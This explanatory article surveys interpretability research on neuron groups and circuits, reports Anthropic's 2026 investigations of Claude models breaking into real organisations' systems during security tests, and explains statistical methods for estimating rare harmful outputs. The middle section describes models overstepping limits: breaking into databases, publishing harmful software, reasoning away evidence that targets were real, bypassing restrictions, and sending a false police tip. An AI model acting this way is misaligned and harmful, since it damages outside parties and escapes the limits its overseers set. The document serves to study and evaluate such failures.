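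So the group mattered, but the experiment doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were necessary. Yavuz studied this question in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons so that a computer could try all 4,096 subsets. The models answered questions that needed two steps, such as finding the main character of *The Lion King* and then that character's enemy. Yavuz copied the values of the 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone. Qwen3-1.7B then began its reply with the answer to the first step in 9 of 11 cases, while copying the values of random neurons never had this effect.

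Four of the 12 neurons were enough to change the *Lion King* answer in Qwen3-1.7B, compared with eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Across the three models, the full group changed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, Yavuz found two non-overlapping sets of neurons that each changed the preference alone, so an explanation that names either set is correct.

Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a second test. If it holds and models are less sure when they are wrong, errors would be especially likely to have several equally good explanations, but Yavuz studied only questions the models had answered correctly.

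A separate experiment shows that a group of neurons can look relevant to a question without being about it. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities when asked for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The same 12 neurons also mattered for new questions. These results could be mistaken for evidence that the neurons store knowledge of capitals.

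Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, and the lead barely changed. Their values were nearly the same whatever the question. The model apparently needs these neurons to be on, but nothing suggests they carry information about Paris. The same check would be useful for the 9.11 error. The verse explanation would be more convincing if replacing the values of the "Bible verse" neurons with those from a comparison the model gets right also fixed the answer.

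Yavuz also found that a group chosen on one wording of a two-step question kept its effect when the question was reworded, but had a much weaker effect on other questions.

### How researchers compare circuits

A circuit is the small set of parts and connections in a model that performs a task. Researchers usually look for one across many prompts, so it could in principle explain a whole class of answers. The parts are mostly attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons and process the information at each word. A connection between two parts is called an edge.

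To find a circuit, researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version, for example "The book on the table" with "The books on the table". They feed an edge the signal it would carry for the corrupted prompt and see how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, they discard the edge, and the edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

The *faithfulness ratio* measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces:

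faithfulness = (change in the output with the circuit alone) / (change in the output with the full model)

Suppose the output is the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural one. The full model's output rises from −0.5 on the corrupted prompt to 0.6 on the original, a change of 1.1. When every edge outside the circuit keeps its corrupted signal, the output only reaches 0.5, a change of 1.0. The circuit's score is the ratio of these changes, 1.0 / 1.1, or about 0.91, where a perfect circuit would score 1.

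The ratio is unreliable for single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a prompt on which it was off by about 20, although most prompts with the same sentence pattern had good scores. The paper traces most such extreme values to a small denominator, which is the change in the full model's output. If that change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio is 21, even though the two outputs differ by only 0.2.

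Researchers often compare two circuits by their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, they contain 180 distinct edges, so the overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. Identical circuits have an overlap of 1. Unlike the faithfulness ratio, the overlap depends only on which edges researchers selected, not on what the circuits do.

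### Different circuits for different sentences

Wu and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same circuit when the wording of a task changes. For one task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, they took 1,000 prompts built from different sentence templates and found a circuit for each prompt individually in the language model GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially.

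Differences between templates also appeared in a second model, Pythia-160M, and in two other tasks: working out who receives an object in a short story, and completing a range of years. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the same task in endlessly many ways. If they are right, repairing the circuit behind an error in one sentence would give no assurance about differently worded sentences.

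Wu and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Other researchers had trained models in which most of the connections are zero, which makes their circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues hoped this would force a model to use a single circuit for every template. As the number of connections fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But in one of the two tasks, the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a similar amount, so the smaller models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

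### Seventy-five circuits that do the same work

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the sentence pattern fixed and varied how common the words were. Their main task was pure copying, in which a model was given five words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

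The circuits looked different. Their overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, and those for rarer words were usually larger. Someone who stopped there might conclude that models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. But circuits for the *same* band, extracted from fresh samples of words, differed almost as much:

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
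|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M parameters | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 points | 10 points |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30 points | 28 points |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45 points | 43 points |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51 points | 49 points |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 76 points | 73 points |

The last two columns show a transfer test. The researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared, then added those found in only one condition. The added edges helped nearly as much with the other bands as with their own, whereas edges specialised for rare words should have helped with rare words and done little for common ones.

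This suggests that a model has several routes that can do the same job, and that small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the models above 70M parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered only 14% to 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model, so requiring an edge to appear in all five is too strict.

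The circuits do the same work on average, but not on every answer. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples, and circuits from different bands agreed about as often as circuits from the same band. Circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of examples with more common words, while circuits for more common words were right on only 71.7% of examples with rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others.

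The result of such a test also depends on which connections count as part of the circuit. Many studies keep every connection leaving a selected component, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, keeping them all raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all five conditions by 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit can look almost perfect.

A transfer test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling most of the attention heads harmed copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling most of the MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules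 used different parts of the model.

The same procedure detected this difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, and each worked almost perfectly on new examples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the procedure can distinguish mechanisms as different as these two. It is weaker evidence that the procedure would work on large models trained on ordinary text, in which two mechanisms may share many parts.

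### How far the two findings fit together

Both papers can be right because they varied different things. A model may copy rare and common words in the same way but handle two sentence patterns differently. Makou and colleagues repeated the main parts of their study using a verb agreement task and again found that circuits for different word frequencies transferred well, but each prompt still followed one fixed pattern.

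Their results weaken Wu and colleagues' argument, which rests mainly on overlap. If circuits with an overlap of 0.37 can do the same work, low overlap between templates doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. But the pattern in GPT-2 small is harder to dismiss as noise. Changing the word frequency lowered the overlap by at most 0.03, whereas changing the template group lowered it from substantial to almost zero. That looks more like the two-rule models than the copying task, although the two teams used different search methods and Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each prompt.

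Some of the templates also differ in more than wording. The verb after "The teachers the parent" depends on the word just before it, while the verb after "The senators like to watch television shows and" depends on words much earlier in the sentence. A model could reasonably need different parts to complete these two prompts. Finding that it does wouldn't show that it also switches circuits when someone rephrases a question without changing its grammar.

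Wu and colleagues describe one transfer test, on these two prompts, whose circuits had an overlap of 0.13. After "The teachers the parent", the model favoured the right verb by 7 percentage points with that prompt's own circuit. With the other prompt's circuit, it favoured the wrong verb by 22 points, so a researcher who relied on that circuit to correct the model's grammar would have made it worse.

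The transfer mostly worked in the other direction. The full model favoured the right verb after "The senators like to watch television shows and" by 35 points, and with the circuit from "The teachers the parent" the margin was still 26. The overlap is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted which transfer would fail. This pair shows that a circuit can backfire on another prompt, but 1,000 prompts make almost 500,000 pairs, so one pair can't show how often that happens.

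Yavuz found that groups of neurons kept their effect when a question was reworded without changing its meaning, which is a reason for some optimism. This finding concerns what the neurons do rather than which edges they belong to. However, a group of neurons that can change an answer explains it much less completely than a circuit that reproduces it.

The missing experiment would combine the two designs by extracting several circuits for each template, keeping the edges that most extractions share, and testing every circuit on every other template. If the circuits transferred well, the differences that Wu and colleagues found would be mostly alternative routes to the same result. If they failed as the two-rule circuits did, an explanation of one error would apply only to sentences with the same pattern.

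Repeating this in larger models would also help. The template comparisons in ordinary models used GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which are tiny by current standards. In the copying study, the largest model had the lowest overlap, at 0.37, but the best transfer, at 97%. If this trend continues in larger models, two circuits may share very little and still perform the same task, but five small models are a weak basis for predicting that.

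## Four Claude break-ins during security tests: a first explanation revised

The circuit studies explained answers of a word or two. In 2026 Anthropic had to explain runs of 10 to 34 hours in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. In July the company mainly blamed the set-up of the tests. Six weeks later, after experiments on the transcripts, it put much more of the blame on the models' own reasoning.

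### What the models did

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure how good its models are at hacking, so it runs them without some of the safeguards in customers' versions. In its prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the machines were connected to the internet. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

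Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three models reached real systems. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database of customer records. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published harmful software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its practice machine, looked for other targets and broke into an unrelated company's systems. In every case the model was still trying to find the flag.

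### The July account

Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic went through 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. It had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of the simulation. The evidence for that belief was mostly the models' written reasoning, which often referred to the internet as a simulation.

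In its July account, Anthropic also compared the three models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. The research model, the newest, stopped after recognising a real company. Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but considered the pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It gave the research model's decision as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism".

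The emphasis on the set-up also affected news coverage. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to explain that a misunderstanding had left the connection open and that the models had not "escaped".

### A fourth incident and a wider search

In August, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a batch that its July search had missed. One transcript contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes the incident briefly. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice machine unreachable and tried to end the task, but a configuration error in the harness prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also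 broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

This is reassuring, but less so than you might expect from the size of the search. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but finding four out of four rules out only detection rates below 40% at the 95% confidence level. The people who designed the search also knew what those four incidents looked like. And the search covered only Anthropic's transcripts, while the UK's AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

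The 481 million runs can't serve as a denominator either. Most of them probably had no open connection and no instruction to attack anything, so a break-in could hardly have happened in them.

### Could Mythos 5 tell that the internet was real?

In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It had since tried several other methods, which changed different parts of the July account.

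Mythos 5's mistake would have been fairly innocent if it had been unable to recognise the real internet. To test this, the researchers showed the output of each action in the run, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether it was real in the other 27%.

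So Mythos 5 could recognise the signs. But the two figures are not fully comparable, because the copies were asked directly and the model in the run was not. The copies also saw each output without the prompt that falsely ruled out internet access. That prompt came from a trusted source, which gave the model in the run a good reason to read ambiguous signs differently.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and that each sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, the odds still favour a simulation by about 50 to 1, and the model is right to call a simulation more likely. After seven independent signs, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The signs it saw were not independent, because a replica good enough to fake one might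 well fake the next, so it would have needed more than seven. Still, the prompt can hardly justify explaining away nearly all the signs it saw.

Anthropic could have separated the effect of the false statement from that of the model's earlier reasoning by showing the copies the original prompt along with each output, but it doesn't report doing this.

In the same comparison, the gap was smaller for the research model, which had spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet was real. It labelled 31% of the evidence from that stretch as real, while a separate copy labelled 66% as real. When the researchers replayed the stretch, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so that mistake was typical of it.

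### Asking the model during the run

The researchers also cut the Mythos 5 transcript off at many points, asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, and sampled its answers. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the harmful software, around action 70, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged that its actions might. By action 250, about 15% did. When the model published the software, around action 1,400, almost none did, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

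This pattern is hard to explain as a single honest mistake that the model never noticed. It fits the first of two problems Anthropic named in September, *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

These answers, too, are only the model's own statements, and they varied with how the researchers asked. When the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

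A model may also admit to bias because the question was leading. The researchers told the research model that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against it, then asked whether this was biased. It at least partly agreed every time. Models tend to agree with the people questioning them, as the flattery episode at OpenAI showed, so these admissions add little to the comparison of 31% with 66%.

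### Changing the evidence

If a mistaken belief caused the break-in, correcting the belief should have prevented it. The researchers tested this by editing the Mythos 5 transcript at a chosen point and resampling from there.

Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added technical details that made the internet look more real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, it acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of replays, whatever the researchers added. In one replay, the model wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

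Stronger signs that the situation was real therefore changed Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions, which is similar to the result of the blackmail experiments.

The model's view of its surroundings did matter when it was told outright that the target was real. When the researchers added a line stating that a machine was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued along its original route, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It apparently stopped when it knew that the target was real, but not when it thought the target might be. Continuing despite that possibility is an example of the second problem Anthropic named, *recklessness*, a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm. Sincerely believing that the target is probably simulated doesn't excuse this, just as believing that a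 bush probably hides a deer doesn't excuse shooting at it.

Another experiment tested whether the model carried on partly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the harmful step | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

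The other two incidents the researchers studied in depth had the same pattern. This pattern casts some doubt on Anthropic's view in July that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. If a reminder loses more than half its effect within three turns, a sentence at the start of a run with nearly 1,900 actions may not help for long. But these replays began after the model had already gone wrong, and a clear limit at the start might have prevented that.

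### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

The most encouraging event in the July account was the research model's decision to stop, and resampling changed the interpretation of this event more than any other. The researchers repeatedly restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. The July conclusion had rested on a single run, which was compatible with almost any rate of backing off.

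The 5.5% figure is harder to interpret for a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions in 43% of runs and within 500 in 94%. But the model may take the company's name seriously in a few runs and never in the others, in which case the figure could stay near 5.5% however long the runs last. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

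The July account was right about why the model stopped. When the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, the model never stopped. They also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves. It stopped every time they wrote that the situation was real, and continued every time they wrote that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of replays, more than double the original rate, so interrupting its reasoning may in itself have had some effect.

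### Opus 4.7 had a different reason

Opus 4.7's reasoning plainly described a real website with real users, so it is wrong to explain its behaviour by saying it thought this was a simulation. When the researchers asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It seemed to assume that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. The July account had already noted this assumption in two of the four runs.

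The researchers then tested both beliefs by adding information just before the attack:

| Added to the transcript | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice in the company's system prohibiting access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

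Making the company look more real had no visible effect, while information about permission had a large one. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, the true rates behind the zeros in the last row could be as high as about 7%.

This explains the attack better than the model's reasoning does, but doesn't excuse the attack. In replays of key moments, Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. All four incidents involved a break-in and the same open connection, but the models' reasons for continuing differed. Teaching models only to recognise the real internet would not have changed Opus 4.7's behaviour. Like Opus 4.7, the early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation, although the researchers have examined that run much less closely.

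### Weak evidence from inside the models

The researchers also checked whether what the models wrote differed from what they represented internally, using a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into written descriptions. They looked at 234 points where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. At 44 of them (19%), the tool's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. The 19% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often the descriptions suggest "real" when a model is in a simulation and correctly says so.

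For the research model, the tool showed stable signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and in none of the answers where it chose to stop. If those were the 15 remaining answers to the same question, chance alone would produce none about half the time, even if the rate were the same.

### The set-up and the model both mattered

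In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, The Next Web draws almost the opposite lesson from the September report. It blames the supply chain for evaluations "rather than four independent model failures", because one partner built all four exercises. The Next Web has a point, and Anthropic agrees that isolating the machines as intended would have prevented the incidents.

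An Anthropic experiment also supports this view. Researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In replays from the point where its practice machine disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to leave, but the harness prevented it.

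But the model matters even when the set-up stays the same. The researchers replayed the incident with Mythos 5 and other models, starting just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of its replays, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back in all of theirs. The Mythos 5 incident therefore has no single root cause, since either a closed connection or a more cautious model would probably have prevented it.

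These replays probably exaggerate how unusual the original models were. The researchers chose each point because the original model had done something harmful there, which makes any model look bad on its own transcript. On all three transcripts, the original model was the least likely to hold back, or close to it. The other models also had to continue from a history they had not written, and only for one turn. The models' ranking changed from point to point. When the research model was about to attack its neighbours, Opus 4.6 would have held back about 85% of the time and the much newer Opus 5 almost never.

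### New runs in a simulated internet

Replays start with most of the damage already done. To see how often models get into such trouble from the beginning, the researchers built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor played the surroundings and adapted them as the run went on. The first column of figures comes from 150 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment | Biased-reasoning score, median (1 is best, 10 worst) |
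|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 5 to 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1 |

The other two columns come from separate tests. The second column's test used coding tasks that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary. The third column's test used 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, each run five times.

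Mythos 5 clearly did worst in the first test. With 150 runs, the margin of error is at most about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are a real improvement on it, but they did no better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, which had both broken into real systems, though the Opus 4.6 involved was an early version. A score of about 20% in this test therefore doesn't show that a model is safe near an open connection.

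Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. The auditor actively tries to provoke misbehaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. A "severely harmful action" can be a break-in, but also faking an identity or deceiving someone. Nobody knows how often models are given impossible tasks with unclear limits in ordinary use. Language models also graded the results, and Anthropic could not check all of their decisions by hand.

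A deeper difficulty is that the test was itself a simulation. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots. When a model causes harm only after correctly concluding that nobody can get hurt, the test can't show whether it would behave well on the real internet or wrongly reach the same conclusion there, as Mythos 5 did.

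The last column also complicates the explanation. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier on tests of behaviour such as biased reasoning, yet Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse on biased reasoning and did severe harm about a quarter as often, so this score doesn't measure what makes Mythos 5 unusual. Anthropic's own figures also contradict its claim that Mythos 5 was always the worst at staying inside the test environment, since Sonnet 4.6 did worse, at 70%.

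### Looking for the cause in training

The company searched its training records for the origin of biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2 to 4% of training episodes. They did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them.

Some training episodes resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website was simulated, which it was. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but the rates in training don't match the models' later behaviour very well. On the tasks where this happened, the rate late in training was 0.14% for Mythos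 5 and 0.21% for Opus 5, even though Opus 5 behaved much better in the simulated exercises.

The best evidence comes from a comparison of two training runs. Anthropic had built training tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting that the task can't be done. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. It now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

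A later experiment started from a half-trained Mythos 5 whose median score for biased reasoning was 6. Finishing the training with a wider set of these tasks brought the score down to 2, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4. Such training therefore probably reduces biased reasoning in simulated tests.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the break-in. It measured a score given by a model, and the case of Opus 4.7 shows that this score is a poor guide to how often a model does harm. With only one training run of each kind, part of the difference could also be ordinary variation between runs. The two original versions of Mythos 5 also differed in that the released one had learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. A model that avoids asking questions might be less likely to check whether a target is in scope, but Anthropic reports no test of that change on its own.

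### An outside inquiry and milder cases

Both accounts come from Anthropic, which trained the models and arranged the tests. In July it was still discussing an outside review with METR, and by September the two had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR could check parts of the September account that other outsiders can't, such as the replays of private transcripts. Anthropic has released only the Mythos 5 transcript.

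On 9 October, Anthropic described a further group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins.

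In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In September, Anthropic had thought the behaviour behind the break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The tip doesn't contradict this, since it was far less serious than a break-in. But models evidently also overstep limits outside hacking exercises, such as when filling in a form.

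The four categories describe what the models did, so they are failure modes rather than causes. "Getting around a restriction" could result from recklessness, misunderstanding what the task allowed, or mistaking the restriction for a technical fault. Anthropic withheld details to protect the organisations, so outsiders have little chance of telling these causes apart.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's temporary restriction on freeway driving, this protects outsiders whatever the causes are. It also means the company will have to study the problem mostly in simulations, where a model's claim that the internet is fake would be true.

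## Rare harmful answers: from found examples to estimated rates

Anthropic explained its models' break-ins after they happened. Developers would rather find rare failures before release, so they search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A successful search proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens, because the searchers deliberately look where failures are likely.

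*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a large search of this kind by Transluce, the lab that studied the 9.11 error. Transluce found more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian.

Chowdhury and colleagues searched in two ways. One used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts. Another language model judged the answers using a list of yes/no questions. Under an early version of the self-harm list, advice to put ice on the skin wrongly counted as harmful. Searching makes such mistakes worse because it selects the answers that the judge flags. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, and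 a search produces 100,000 answers, ten of them harmful. The search would report about 100 false finds and at most ten real ones. The researchers had people check the finds, and revised the questions until the judge consistently agreed with those people.

They then estimated how often each behaviour occurs by running the models many more times. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others nearly always. These are rates for the prompts the search had found. The failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people send such prompts:

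failure rate in use = sum over all prompts of P(prompt) × P(failure | prompt)

Suppose a model answers the lifeboat question in Russian 30% of the time. If one message in 10,000 resembles that question, the model fails this way 30 times per million messages, but if one in 10 million does, it fails 0.03 times per million. The catalogue can't show which frequency is closer to the truth, but a company with records of its users' messages could find out.

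### What a clean test can rule out

A developer who tests a model on randomly chosen uses can estimate the failure rate directly, but a rare failure may never appear. The *rule of three* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test. If there are no failures in *n* random trials, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the chance of seeing *n* successes in a row when the failure rate is *p*. The limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

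(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. If people then use the model 10 million times, that still allows 10,000 failures. The real number may be zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. Lowering the limit to ten failures would take 3 million clean trials. (The exact interval described earlier keeps 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is slightly higher, at about 3.7/*n*.)

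The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 prompts run 100 times each, and failures depend mostly on the prompt, the developer has effectively tested only 30 cases. Under the rule, up to 10% of prompts could then still cause failures. The failure must also be possible in the trials. For example, a model can't break into an outside system during a run with no internet connection.

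Transluce has worked on the opposite limit. Its "propensity bound" is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers fit a description, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page. Transluce trained other models to write realistic prompts, using the bound to guide them, which helps when the behaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. A high bound shows that a prompt is dangerous, but a low one is no evidence of safety because the true rate could be far higher. The bound applies only to the prompts that the search produced.

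### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single answer can hide. They took 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain bank details, and used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. They asked each model once at temperature 0, then 10,000 times at temperature 1, where the answers vary. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

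| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request that got one harmful answer in 10,000 the same as one that got 5,000, so it is not a failure rate. But it does show that a refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse next time. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer, since Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B only after about 1,000 answers per request.

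With so many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that always refused would still appear to give a harmful answer to 63% of the requests. Olmo's results suggest a lower error rate. Even if every answer flagged as harmful from Olmo was a false alarm, the judge made a mistake on only about one answer in 50,000. At that rate, a model that always refused would appear to answer 18% of requests harmfully, far below Llama's 74%. The judge could still wrongly flag Llama's answers more often than Olmo's.

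### Sampling from a less safe model

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and a failure that happens once in a million answers would usually still not appear. *Importance sampling* avoids much of this work. Researchers sample from a second model that fails more often, then correct for the difference:

estimated rate = average of [h × P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe model)]

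Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and the unsafe one gives it half the time. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 runs of the unsafe model, about 250 answers are harmful, and the average is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate. 500 runs of the original model would produce no harmful answer 95% of the time.

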